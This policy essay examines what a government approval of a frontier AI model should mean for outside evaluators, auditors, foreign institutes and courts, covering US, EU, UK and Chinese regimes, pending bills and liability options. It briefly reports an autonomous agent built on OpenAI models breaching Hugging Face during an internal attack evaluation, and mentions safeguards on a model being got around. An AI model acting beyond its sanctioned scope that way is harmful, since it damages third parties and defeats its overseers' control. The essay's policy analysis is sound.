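# When a regulator approves a frontier AI model: what the approval should mean for independent assessments

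## What an approval is and what it could do to other assessments

Governments have begun to examine the most capable AI models before developers release them. In China, a company needs the state's agreement before offering such a model to the public. In the United States, the process is formally voluntary but less so in practice. Foreign testing institutes, private auditors, university researchers and courts also have reasons to judge a model for themselves, and they may reach a different conclusion from the authority that allowed its release. There is no settled view on what the authority's decision should mean for their work.

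Suppose a national authority tests a new model for thirty days, mainly to see whether it can help with cyberattacks, and then lets the developer release it. Three weeks later, a university group finds a simple prompt that gets the model to give detailed help with growing a dangerous virus. A foreign government's testing institute, which has never had access to the model, asks the developer for it so that it can check. A customer who lost money because of the model's mistakes sues. The developer tells all of them that the authority has already examined the model and passed it. How good that reply is depends on who hears it and what "passed" meant.

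Events in 2026 roughly match both halves of the example. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) reports that the US government suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 after another company found a way around its safeguards and told officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 more than three months after the company first signalled that it would grant access. The article attributes the delay partly to US restrictions on foreign users, which had complicated the talks.

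### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the abilities of the best existing models. Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, notes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this makes the term a moving benchmark. A rule about frontier models therefore covers different models each year.

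An approval is a public authority's decision that a developer may release a model, where the developer needs that decision by law or in practice. A clearance is weaker. It means that the authority has looked at the model and does not object, but has not certified that the model is safe. A clearance alone does not show whether the authority searched thoroughly and found nothing, searched for only one kind of danger, or ran out of time, and this matters to anyone who later wants to rely on it.

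An independent assessment is an evaluation or audit of a model or its developer by a body that is neither the developer nor the approving authority. In an evaluation, somebody tests what the model can do or can be made to do. In an audit, somebody checks whether the developer keeps to its safety procedures and legal duties. The assessors are a mixed group:

- Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, test models directly.
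- Licensed auditors would do so for a fee. Bills in Congress would create them under the name of independent verification organizations (IVOs), and the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) reserves the very word "assessment" for their reviews, a much narrower usage than the one here.
- Research groups such as METR, a nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, work partly by agreement with developers and partly on models that anyone can use.
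- Courts run no tests. A judge or jury hearing a lawsuit listens to experts who have, and then decides whether the developer must pay.

Whether an assessor is independent depends on the decision being made. CAISI is an outside assessor for the British government, but an American court weighing a review by the National Security Agency (NSA) would have reason to give CAISI's agreement less weight than a second independent opinion, because both are part of the same government.

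### Five possible effects

At its most restrictive, an approval could forbid anyone else from testing the model or from publishing the results. Under a ban on testing, the university group in the example would have broken the law by entering its prompt. No American, EU or British rule attaches either ban to a government's decision on a model. It is easier to imagine a narrower ban, in which the government tells the developer not to share the model with particular outsiders. The US government has a framework for reviewing models but has not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) includes, among the things outsiders cannot tell, whether the framework precludes sharing models with foreign governments.

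An approval, or the statute behind it, could also displace other governments' requirements. Federal law can override state law on the same subject, which is called preemption. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, describes a version of the bill that would preempt California, New York and Illinois laws on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Congress cannot preempt European requirements, so an American approval would displace one only if the EU agreed to accept the approval.

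A ban on voluntary research and an end to compulsory audits affect different people, though people may describe either as the end of outside testing. A ban restricts researchers, including those who use only the public product and ask the developer for nothing. Ending a compulsory audit releases the developer from a duty and restricts nobody, so outside testing continues wherever the developer consents or the tester doesn't need consent. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. He said that Anthropic would do it regardless, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly made the same commitment, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Repealing an audit law would not change those commitments.

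Losing compulsory audits would still matter. A tester with only the public product cannot see the developer's internal logs, test the model without its safeguards, or read the safety team's findings. A compulsory audit can provide this access even when the company is reluctant. A voluntary arrangement provides it only while a company is willing, and the willing companies are probably not the ones that most need an audit.

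An approval could also shield the developer from liability. Everyone could still test the model and publish their findings, and the customer in the example could read them all, but the court would have to dismiss the claim because the authority had approved the model. A research group that found a serious fault could still embarrass the developer and warn the regulator, but it could no longer help an injured person recover compensation. Legislators can make the shield partial, for instance by covering only the risks that the authority examined.

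Or the approval could simply count as evidence. The court, the foreign institute and the auditor would each reach their own conclusions, giving the authority's decision some weight. That weight should depend on what the authority looked for. In the example, it checked whether the model would help with cyberattacks, so its decision is barely relevant to the virus. The weight should also depend on how much the authority discloses, since a reader who does not know the tests or the pass mark has little to judge the decision by except the authority's reputation. A stronger version is a presumption that an approved model is acceptable, which anyone who disagrees must overturn with evidence.

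Control over who gets the model, and when, is the easiest effect to overlook because it can operate without any rule about other assessments. Before release, an outside tester depends on the developer for access. If a government asks for the model first, or has a say in who gets it next, other testers may get two days instead of three weeks, an older version, or no access at all. An institute left without access has no legal decision to appeal. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes access to frontier models as fragmented and ad hoc, with companies deciding case by case while governments try to reclaim some control.

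### Who can approve a model today

American law does not provide for approval of frontier models. The closest thing is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It directs several agencies to build a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government may choose together. Under section 3(c), the order's provisions on frontier models do not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or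 permits.

The 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. The order provides for access and for a decision about whether a model crosses the threshold, but not for a verdict that the model is fit for release. A developer that completes the whole process has therefore been through a review and holds, at most, a clearance.

The framework is also narrow in scope. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, wrote that it is for models that represent a meaningful step up in cyber capability, not for incremental versions. Many releases would therefore never go through the process, and those that did would be checked for only one family of risks. Sacks also wrote that cutting the window from 90 days in an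 earlier draft to 30 calendar days would let companies comply without delaying their releases. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of further gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days prove too short to find the problems.

It is unclear whether developers can really decline. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, and in July the administration reportedly gave OpenAI a "green light" for the broad launch of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress concludes that the government now runs a de facto licensing system. The think tank is a regular critic of this administration, and some of its article is about what officials might do with such power rather than what they have done. But a less partisan source, a law firm's client note on Mondaq, also advised that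 participation might prove close to mandatory, because refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage a developer's reputation. "Clearance" seems the right word for what a developer gets at the end, though a prudent developer would not launch without it.

Outsiders have little way to check even that. The administration finalized the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that it had not released the text. The text was still unpublished when Conner wrote on October 13. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that the order also contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. A foreign institute therefore has no public document that explains how much weight to give an American clearance or how to get onto the list of early testers. CAISI's own testing,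 which began earlier under voluntary agreements with developers, is no more open. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

In the European Union, by contrast, a developer may put a general-purpose model on the market without prior consent, though it has to meet the obligations of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can then take action against the developer. Its enforcement powers over such models took effect on August 2, 2026. According to the Commission, the office can demand information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, require measures to reduce risk, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also require a company to restrict,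 withdraw or recall a model. The office prefers to start with informal compliance talks and use its formal powers only when those are not enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that, for an evaluation, the office may appoint independent experts from a scientific panel and may ask for the source code.

The AI Office does not approve models, so Europe has no approval that anyone else could defer to. A model that has been on sale in Paris for six months without objection from the office has not been cleared, because the office may not have examined it. The office does take an interest in what outsiders have found. In late August 2026 it sent developers its first formal requests for information, and one set covered independent external evaluations, safety, security and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use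 Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

UK AISI has neither kind of power. It can't permit or stop a release, and it tests by agreement with developers, who can ignore its advice. Its influence depends on its skill and on continued access, which is not secure. The institute was among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, but a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it did not receive a later version (report carried by Business Standard).

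China comes nearest to a binding approval. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not to those that only develop or use it. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, as most chatbots could, the company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, officials examine the filing and test the model, and companies wait for acceptance before they launch. The company may do the security assessment itself or hire somebody to do it, and much of the work is checking that the model's answers comply with Chinese rules on political and other unlawful content. An accepted filing is therefore good evidence that a chatbot will refuse to discuss certain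 subjects, but it says little about whether the chatbot could help somebody break into a power station.

### Two proposals for a binding American gate

Several people want the United States to go further than a voluntary review. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing by the Department of Energy in autumn 2025, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported. Two proposals from the second half of 2026 are more specific about what a compulsory review would decide.

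Mike Sexton's *Check Before Launch*, published by the centre-left think tank Third Way on August 20, 2026, proposes a compulsory evaluation of whether each frontier model is safe to release. A model that fails would stay off the market. Either CAISI or licensed IVOs could do the evaluations. CAISI is the straightforward choice because it is already part of the government and can more easily use classified information, but Sexton puts its budget at $15 million and says it needs at least $100 million a year. He also worries that agencies are slow and that a White House with direct authority over releases could use it for reasons unrelated to safety. IVOs would be further from politics, but the companies they audit would pay them, and under a badly designed scheme they could approve models without proper scrutiny. Sexton objects that the existing IVO bills, including the FRONTIER Act, never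 require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model.

The proposal remains a think tank's memo, and Sexton does not discuss whether people could still sue over a model that had passed, or whether states and foreign governments could still demand their own tests. He does suggest that an approval should not be final. He wants decisions to be time-limited and reversible, with evaluation continuing after release, and he calls a finding of safety "an assessment, not a scientific fact".

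Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced the American AI Security Act on September 18, 2026, and introduced it on November 10 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes how the bill would work. Before first releasing a covered model, and again before deploying a substantially modified one, a developer would have to give the NSA the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 more, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

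That last provision protects companies from a slow agency. It also means that, under the same statute, one model could reach the market after a thorough review and another because the agency missed its deadline, with no finding about the second. A court or foreign regulator that gave weight to lawful release would give the same weight to both releases. Under the rule on modifications, the NSA's decision would apply to a particular version, so a researcher who found a fault in a later version, after changes too small to trigger a new review, would not be contradicting the NSA.

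The House has referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, which looks unlikely. Gottheimer's party will control both chambers in the next Congress, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). He could reintroduce the bill then with better prospects, though the roundup also reports that nobody yet knows what the new majority will do about AI.

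Gottheimer told an audience in Washington on November 17 that outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. He is surely right about classified threats. That is a reason to have a government review, but it leaves open whether outside organizations should stop testing once the government has finished. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, quotes Amodei as saying that the government should be able to block a model found, "in light of third-party assessment", to present unacceptable risks. Under that system, the outside assessment comes first and the government bases its decision partly on it, so an approval that ended outside assessment would deprive the government of some of its evidence for the next decision.

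People who agree that a government should have such a gate can therefore still disagree about how its approval should affect other assessments. Some think one approval should settle the matter, so that no other body may demand a new assessment or penalize the developer for releasing an approved model. Others would treat the approval as evidence, possibly strong evidence, that courts and other regulators must weigh but may reject. Still others think independent assessment should continue exactly as before, whatever the authority has decided.

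## The case for letting one approval settle the matter

If one approval settled the matter, researchers might keep testing the model, but no one would have to act on their findings until the regulator changed its decision.

Few people believe that one approval should settle the matter entirely. The members of Congress who come closest to this view want uniform national rules, which would stop states from requiring their own audits but would not make anybody's approval final. The Trump administration keeps its own review secret, which leaves open whether a British institute may test the same model. Technology companies complain through a trade association that state laws differ, but they are not trying to keep outside assessors away altogether. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that relies largely on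 measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

### Certainty for developers and customers

A hospital group might spend a year building its records system around a newly approved model. If a state auditor or a foreign regulator can reopen the decision at any time, the hospital cannot know whether the model will still be on sale when the system is ready, and the developer cannot promise that it will be. Finality may also help the approving authority, because a company has a reason to show reviewers its worst test results when it gets a definite decision in return. If it expects three more reviews, it has a reason to withhold them.

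Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants to give developers "clear rules of the road", and his office presents the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. In November 2025, Trump said that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, told a Washington panel on December 1 that the country needs a harmonized approach and that preemption is not an objective for its own sake (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

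Schruers gave the example of online safety laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it. No company can plan sensibly around rules like that. Audits rarely conflict in this way. Duplicate audits are mostly a problem of cost, since a developer audited once for Illinois and again for another state pays twice but can obey both laws.

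After a final approval, the hospital would know which rules apply and who can fine the developer, but not whether somebody will find a way around the model's safeguards next month. If somebody did, the hospital would presumably want to know, even if that made last year's purchase look unwise.

### Delay and cost

Each additional reviewer with the power to block a release adds waiting time and another chance that an acceptable model is wrongly kept off the market. The release has to wait for the slowest reviewer. This is a good argument against giving five bodies a veto, but a weak one against allowing an assessor who can only publish an opinion.

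It also has little force against the state laws now in dispute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report safety incidents. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of whether developers comply with their safeguards, starting in 2028. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) lists these duties, and none of them requires a developer to wait for a state's permission.

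CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, of which about $561 billion would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind. States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, and Illinois became the first to require audits of frontier developers only in 2026, so hardly any of the $600 billion can have come from audits. Schruers's point that inconsistent rules weigh most on small businesses doesn't apply to these audits either, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model is not small.

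Still, paying several firms to ask the same questions is wasteful. Under mutual recognition of audits, two states could agree on a test protocol and accept the same audit report, with each free to draw its own conclusions. Schruers himself suggested borrowing criteria from established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, calls the political version "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws that become a national standard before Congress acts. OpenAI and Anthropic both helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, according to a journalist quoted by Broadband Breakfast.

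Congress can bind all fifty states by statute, whereas a state can leave an informal alignment at its next legislative session. A shared protocol would also need evaluation methods, metrics for loss of control and certified assessors, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, warns that these do not yet exist and will take years to build. That is a problem for mutual recognition, but a worse one for making a single approval final, because if nobody yet knows how to test for loss of control, one authority's test should not bind everyone else.

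### One body that answers for the whole decision

A biosecurity institute will get the blame for an outbreak if it passes a dangerous model, but it won't hear from the patients who miss out on medicines that a rejected model could help researchers find. Its caution is reasonable given its job, but one public authority can weigh the lost medicines as well as the danger. Voters and legislators also know whom to blame if that authority gets the balance wrong, whereas each of six reviewers could say that it relied on the other five.

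The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the nearest bill to this position, adopts the first half of the argument. Its benchmark, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", means that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. But a licensed verification organization hired by the developer makes that judgment first, and the commerce secretary can step in with an emergency order, so the bill does not leave the judgment to a public official or any other single body.

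The argument is a sound reason to deny specialists a veto, but not a reason to do without their findings. An authority weighing the risk of a virus against the hope of a medicine needs a source for its estimate of the risk. Accountability also depends on being able to see the reasoning. While the American framework remains unpublished, voters cannot tell whether officials weighed the benefits well, or at all.

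### Leaks and accidents

Each body that handles an unreleased model adds staff, contractors and computers that a spy or thief might compromise. The most valuable thing to steal is the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Test results can also be dangerous, because a report on how to make a model design malware would help people who want to do that.

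Testing can also cause harm when no one steals the model. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced attacks, and it involved an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). More testers mean more places where a similar breach could start. But this one started at the developer, so excluding outsiders would not have prevented it. The incident better supports strict containment rules for everyone who tests, including the developer.

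How much exposure an assessor adds depends on the kind of access. Sending a copy of the weights to a foreign laboratory is risky, much more so than letting its staff use the model on the developer's own machines. The FRONTIER Act takes the latter approach for its annual compliance audits. A developer may require auditors to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. For the licensed verification organizations, the security rules must be narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The assessor must also report any material limit on its access, which lets readers of its report judge what it might have missed.

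Evaluators working on-site may be unable to use their own tools, and a developer that controls the site can limit their time there. On-site access also doesn't help with classified intelligence, such as a particular power grid's weaknesses, which officials may be unable to show a foreign institute anywhere. The case for secrecy is strongest for such intelligence, but officials can withhold it and still let the institute test the model with its own methods.

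### Conflicting verdicts

If the US approves a model and the UK warns against it, many people will not know whom to believe. Some will give up on both, and others will pick the answer they prefer. Such conflicts are more likely while assessment methods are immature, because two competent teams could reach different conclusions without either making a mistake. Schruers was right to tell the December panel that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure.

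Many apparent conflicts would also disappear if people knew that the assessors had tested for different things, such as help with cyberattacks and help with biological viruses. When assessors really disagree, silencing one of them would leave the public less confused but no better informed, which seems unhelpful to a hospital or anyone else who has to decide whether to use the model.

### What section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would do

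Obernolte introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the cosponsors. Section 9 would prohibit states and local governments from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting.

The auditing area is broad. It includes any assessment, certification or verification by somebody other than the developer of how the developer handles catastrophic risks. It also takes in requirements to obtain an approval before releasing a model, or to give an assessor access to the weights, training data or source code. Section 9 then lists what states may still do:

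- apply general laws that do not target AI developers, which would presumably include ordinary negligence law;
- regulate the businesses and people who deploy or use AI, through consumer protection, civil rights, contract, criminal or privacy law, for example, as long as developers acquire no new duties about how they develop, train, evaluate or release models;
- protect minors from harms caused by AI systems;
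- set rules for the AI that state governments themselves buy or use.

Illinois could therefore no longer require OpenAI to have an audit for catastrophic risk. It could probably still refuse to buy any model that had not passed one, since the fourth exception covers procurement. It might also be able to require a hospital to commission tests before using a model, but it could not require the developer to give the testers access to its files.

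Section 9 binds only states and local governments, so voluntary assessments could continue. The bill would also require an independent compliance audit every year for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The very largest would also have to retain a licensed verification organization. The ban on state requirements would apply whether or not any authority had examined a particular model, and no official would have to approve a model before release. Section 9 therefore determines which government can set requirements, including for audits, but gives no special force to a model's approval.

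The ban does cover more companies than the federal duties that would replace the state laws. It protects companies of any size that build or train an AI model. A developer that had spent $800 million over three years would not need an audit under the federal bill, and no state could require one for catastrophic risk.

States could also argue that the word "new" exempts laws already enacted. The sponsors evidently intend the clause to cover those laws, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. A court might have to decide which reading is correct.

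### The objections to displacing state audits

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much larger draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. That draft would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years. In *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), Trahan's office described it as raising the leading state laws on transparency and audits to national standards. Labor unions and consumer advocates rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

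In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it preempted so much. The sponsors then spent seven weeks narrowing the preemption clause, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases, and the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had criticized the draft, came out in support of the bill.

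The narrower clause is also permanent. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, objects to this and to the clause taking effect at once, while the market for licensed verifiers will take years to set up. The bill's timetable partly supports this objection. The annual compliance audits need no licensed verifier and would be due within a year of enactment, so Illinois, whose audits start in 2028, might lose little time. But the first licensed assessments would not come until a year after the Commerce Department had licensed a verifier able to do the work. Developers would also have up to a year to publish the federal version of the safety plans that California already requires.

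The group also fears that courts will apply the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers. This looks unlikely for audits, since the text on them mentions catastrophic risk at every point. The incident-reporting part is looser because it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without saying that the incident must be catastrophic, so a state rule requiring developers of medical AI to report dangerous errors could be at risk.

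Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, told the December panel that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, which is roughly how section 9 divides the work. Yet his Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and section 9 would have barred most of it. Fiefia's position makes sense if the federal government actually acts. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, told the same panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. Such a law would give companies a common standard, and courts could resolve any direct conflicts under ordinary preemption rules.

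### Where the bill stands

On September 17 Obernolte said he hoped the House Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing in November and that a package including the bill might be eligible for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Reports from late November describe a rewrite and mention no hearing. On November 19 Trahan released an outline under which federal law would preempt weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place, an arrangement known as a floor. She had not published the full text by November 29. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize.

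If the federal standard were only a floor, section 9 would lose most of its value to people who want one answer. Illinois could keep an audit stricter than the federal one, other states could add theirs, and somebody would have to decide which laws counted as more protective. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who joins his party's House leadership in January, accepts that federal rules may displace state ones once Congress sets a reasonable standard, but he would reject any bill that made the federal standard a ceiling. He is drafting his own bill on testing and audits, which would also set a floor.

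The FRONTIER Act and Gottheimer's bill will both lapse with the current Congress. Any successor would need Trump's signature, and he has resisted measures that he thinks would hold the industry back. At the December panel, Schruers expected some progress at the federal level, but neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive law within a year.

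## The case for giving an approval weight without making it final

Judges, foreign regulators and auditors will keep encountering models that some authority has already approved, whatever Congress decides about state laws. On the middle position, they should start from the approval and have a reason when they depart from it.

This would burden the university group in the opening example very little, because a working prompt is a reason to depart from the approval. An authority that searches for a fault and finds none has shown only that the fault is hard to find, so one reproducible counterexample outweighs a month of fruitless searching. Whether the model should then come off the market is a separate question, which depends on how much harm the prompt could do and how easily the developer can block it. The foreign institute might gain the most. If it has grounds to trust the American tests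 for cyberattacks, it can skip its own and spend its short time with the model on biological viruses.

### How much weight

American judges have had a test for something similar since *Skidmore v. Swift*, a 1944 Supreme Court case about overtime pay. Seven employees of a meatpacking plant spent about four nights a week in the company's fire hall, free to sleep or play pool as long as they answered alarms. They sued to have those hours counted as work. The federal official who administered the wage law had published a bulletin on such cases, and he told the Court that all the hours on call should count except those for sleeping and eating. Congress had not specified how much weight, if any, courts should give his opinion.

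Justice Jackson, writing for the Court, held that the administrator's rulings did not bind judges, partly because he had not heard both sides before making them. Judges should still consult the rulings, because he had more experience with the problem than a judge was likely to have. The weight of a ruling would depend on "the thoroughness evident in its consideration, the validity of its reasoning", its consistency with his earlier and later statements, and anything else that made it persuasive. The Court then sent the case back without adopting his answer.

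*Skidmore* concerns an official's view of how a statute applies, so it does not settle how a court should treat a safety test. Its reasoning carries over fairly well, though. The word "evident" is important because a judge can give credit only for care that she can see. While the American review stays secret, a court in Illinois could not tell thirty days of hard work by the NSA's best people from thirty days of neglect, so neither would deserve much weight. Officials could fix this without revealing any method of attack by publishing which risks they tested for, how long they spent, whether they tried the model without its safeguards, and what result would have counted as a failure.

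In a passage of the opinion that is more helpful to developers, Jackson wrote that the standards the government enforces and those that decide private claims should differ only for "very good reasons". Ludlum, a research fellow writing for the National Agricultural Law Center, also reads the decision as recognizing the value of uniformity. A developer could cite the passage to argue that a jury shouldn't second-guess the NSA. The argument would be stronger if the NSA set a safety standard for models and not only a threshold of cyber capability, because a court can find a developer careless about something other than cyber capability without contradicting the NSA.

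### What medicines regulators do

*Skidmore* is less helpful for a product that changes after the official has reviewed it. Medicines regulators deal with such products constantly, and they often have to decide how to use another authority's assessment, because companies usually want to sell the same drug in many countries and few of those countries can afford a full review of every drug. The World Health Organization's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) distinguishes reliance from recognition, which people tend to confuse. Under reliance, an authority gives significant weight to another authority's assessment but remains responsible for its own decision. Under recognition, it accepts the other authority's decision without further assessment. Recognition usually requires binding legal provisions, and countries that want mutual recognition normally have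 to show first that their regulatory systems are equivalent.

Someone who wants an American approval to settle the matter in London is asking for recognition. Reliance is the middle position, and WHO describes four degrees of it, each involving more work than the last:

- The authority checks that the product is the same one the first authority assessed.
- It also checks that the findings apply locally. A drug that keeps well in one climate may spoil in another.
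- It carries out a shortened review of the data, using the first authority's report.
- The two authorities assess the product together and then decide separately.

All of these could work for AI models, but the first step, establishing sameness, is harder than it sounds. For a drug, sameness means the same ingredients, strength, manufacturing process and intended use, among other things, and the manufacturer has to confirm it. An AI developer can change what a model does without changing its weights, by rewriting its standing instructions, relaxing a filter or connecting it to new tools. A finding that a chatbot can't carry out a cyberattack is of little use once the developer lets it run code on other people's computers. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a substantial modification covers some of these changes. Its examples are a new fine-tuning option for customers, the release of a weight,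 and a new feature, where the change is significant enough to call for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. For changes below that threshold, an assessor would have to judge how much of the old finding still holds.

WHO also says that authorities that want others to rely on them should publish their assessment reports, and it counts lack of access to complete assessments as a major barrier to reliance. If a report has to stay confidential, two authorities can sign an agreement to share it privately. The NSA could do this with UK AISI even if it published nothing.

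WHO also recommends, with some exceptions, relying on an original assessment rather than on a decision that relied on someone else's. For AI, this seems worth enforcing strictly, since five governments might otherwise approve a model based on one test, and a court would mistake their approvals for five independent assessments.

Medical device regulators have taken up the same approach. IMDRF (2026), their international forum, recommends it as a way to cope with limited resources. APACMed (2026), a trade association for device makers in Asia and the Pacific, calls it a necessity, though its members would benefit from fewer full reviews. Scarcity is at least as good an argument for AI, because few public bodies can test a frontier model at all. But WHO insists that a relying authority still needs competent staff of its own. If every other institute relied on CAISI and let its own testers go,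 nobody would be left to notice CAISI's mistakes.

Medicines regulators also have an advantage over AI institutes, because companies can submit drug applications around the world in a common format and many authorities follow the same international guidelines. To build trust, WHO advises regulators to exchange reports first and then move on to joint assessments, perhaps starting with lower-risk products. For AI institutes, an incremental version of an existing model might be a sensible place to start.

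### Four ways to write weight into liability law

A foreign institute can decide for itself how far to rely on an approval. Legislators may make that decision for a judge hearing a lawsuit, and they have roughly four options.

The strongest legal effect an approval could have is immunity, under which nobody can recover damages from the developer. Under an affirmative defense, the developer has to prove some fact, such as that it held a certificate, and then wins even if it was careless. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the developer took proper care, or is not liable, until the injured person produces enough evidence to the contrary. How much evidence is enough can vary widely. The weakest option is to make the assessment admissible, so that the jury hears about it along with the other evidence but isn't told to start from it.

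California's legislature moved down most of this list in eighteen months. Senate Bill 813 originally concerned how long occupational therapists must keep client records, according to the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). By March 2025 its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, had rewritten it so that the state's attorney general would designate private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be an affirmative defense to any claim except one of intentional misconduct.

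The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for the April hearing, called this "near total immunity". That was fair, since a defendant would only have to produce the certificate. The defense covered businesses that used the model as well as its developer. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software, puts the cars on the road anyway, and kills a pedestrian. The family could not recover damages from either the company or the developer. A company would even have a reason not to look for faults, because faults it didn't know about could not make its conduct intentional.

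Consumer lawyers opposed the bill, arguing that courts could already consider a developer's compliance with a good standard and disregard a bad one. The California Chamber of Commerce also opposed it, objecting that terms such as "heightened care" had no clear meaning and that the certifiers would exclude industry. A group of academics and civil society experts supported it, arguing that independent experts could revise safety standards faster than a government agency and that legal clarity would help people trust and adopt AI. The bill's sponsor, an organization called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

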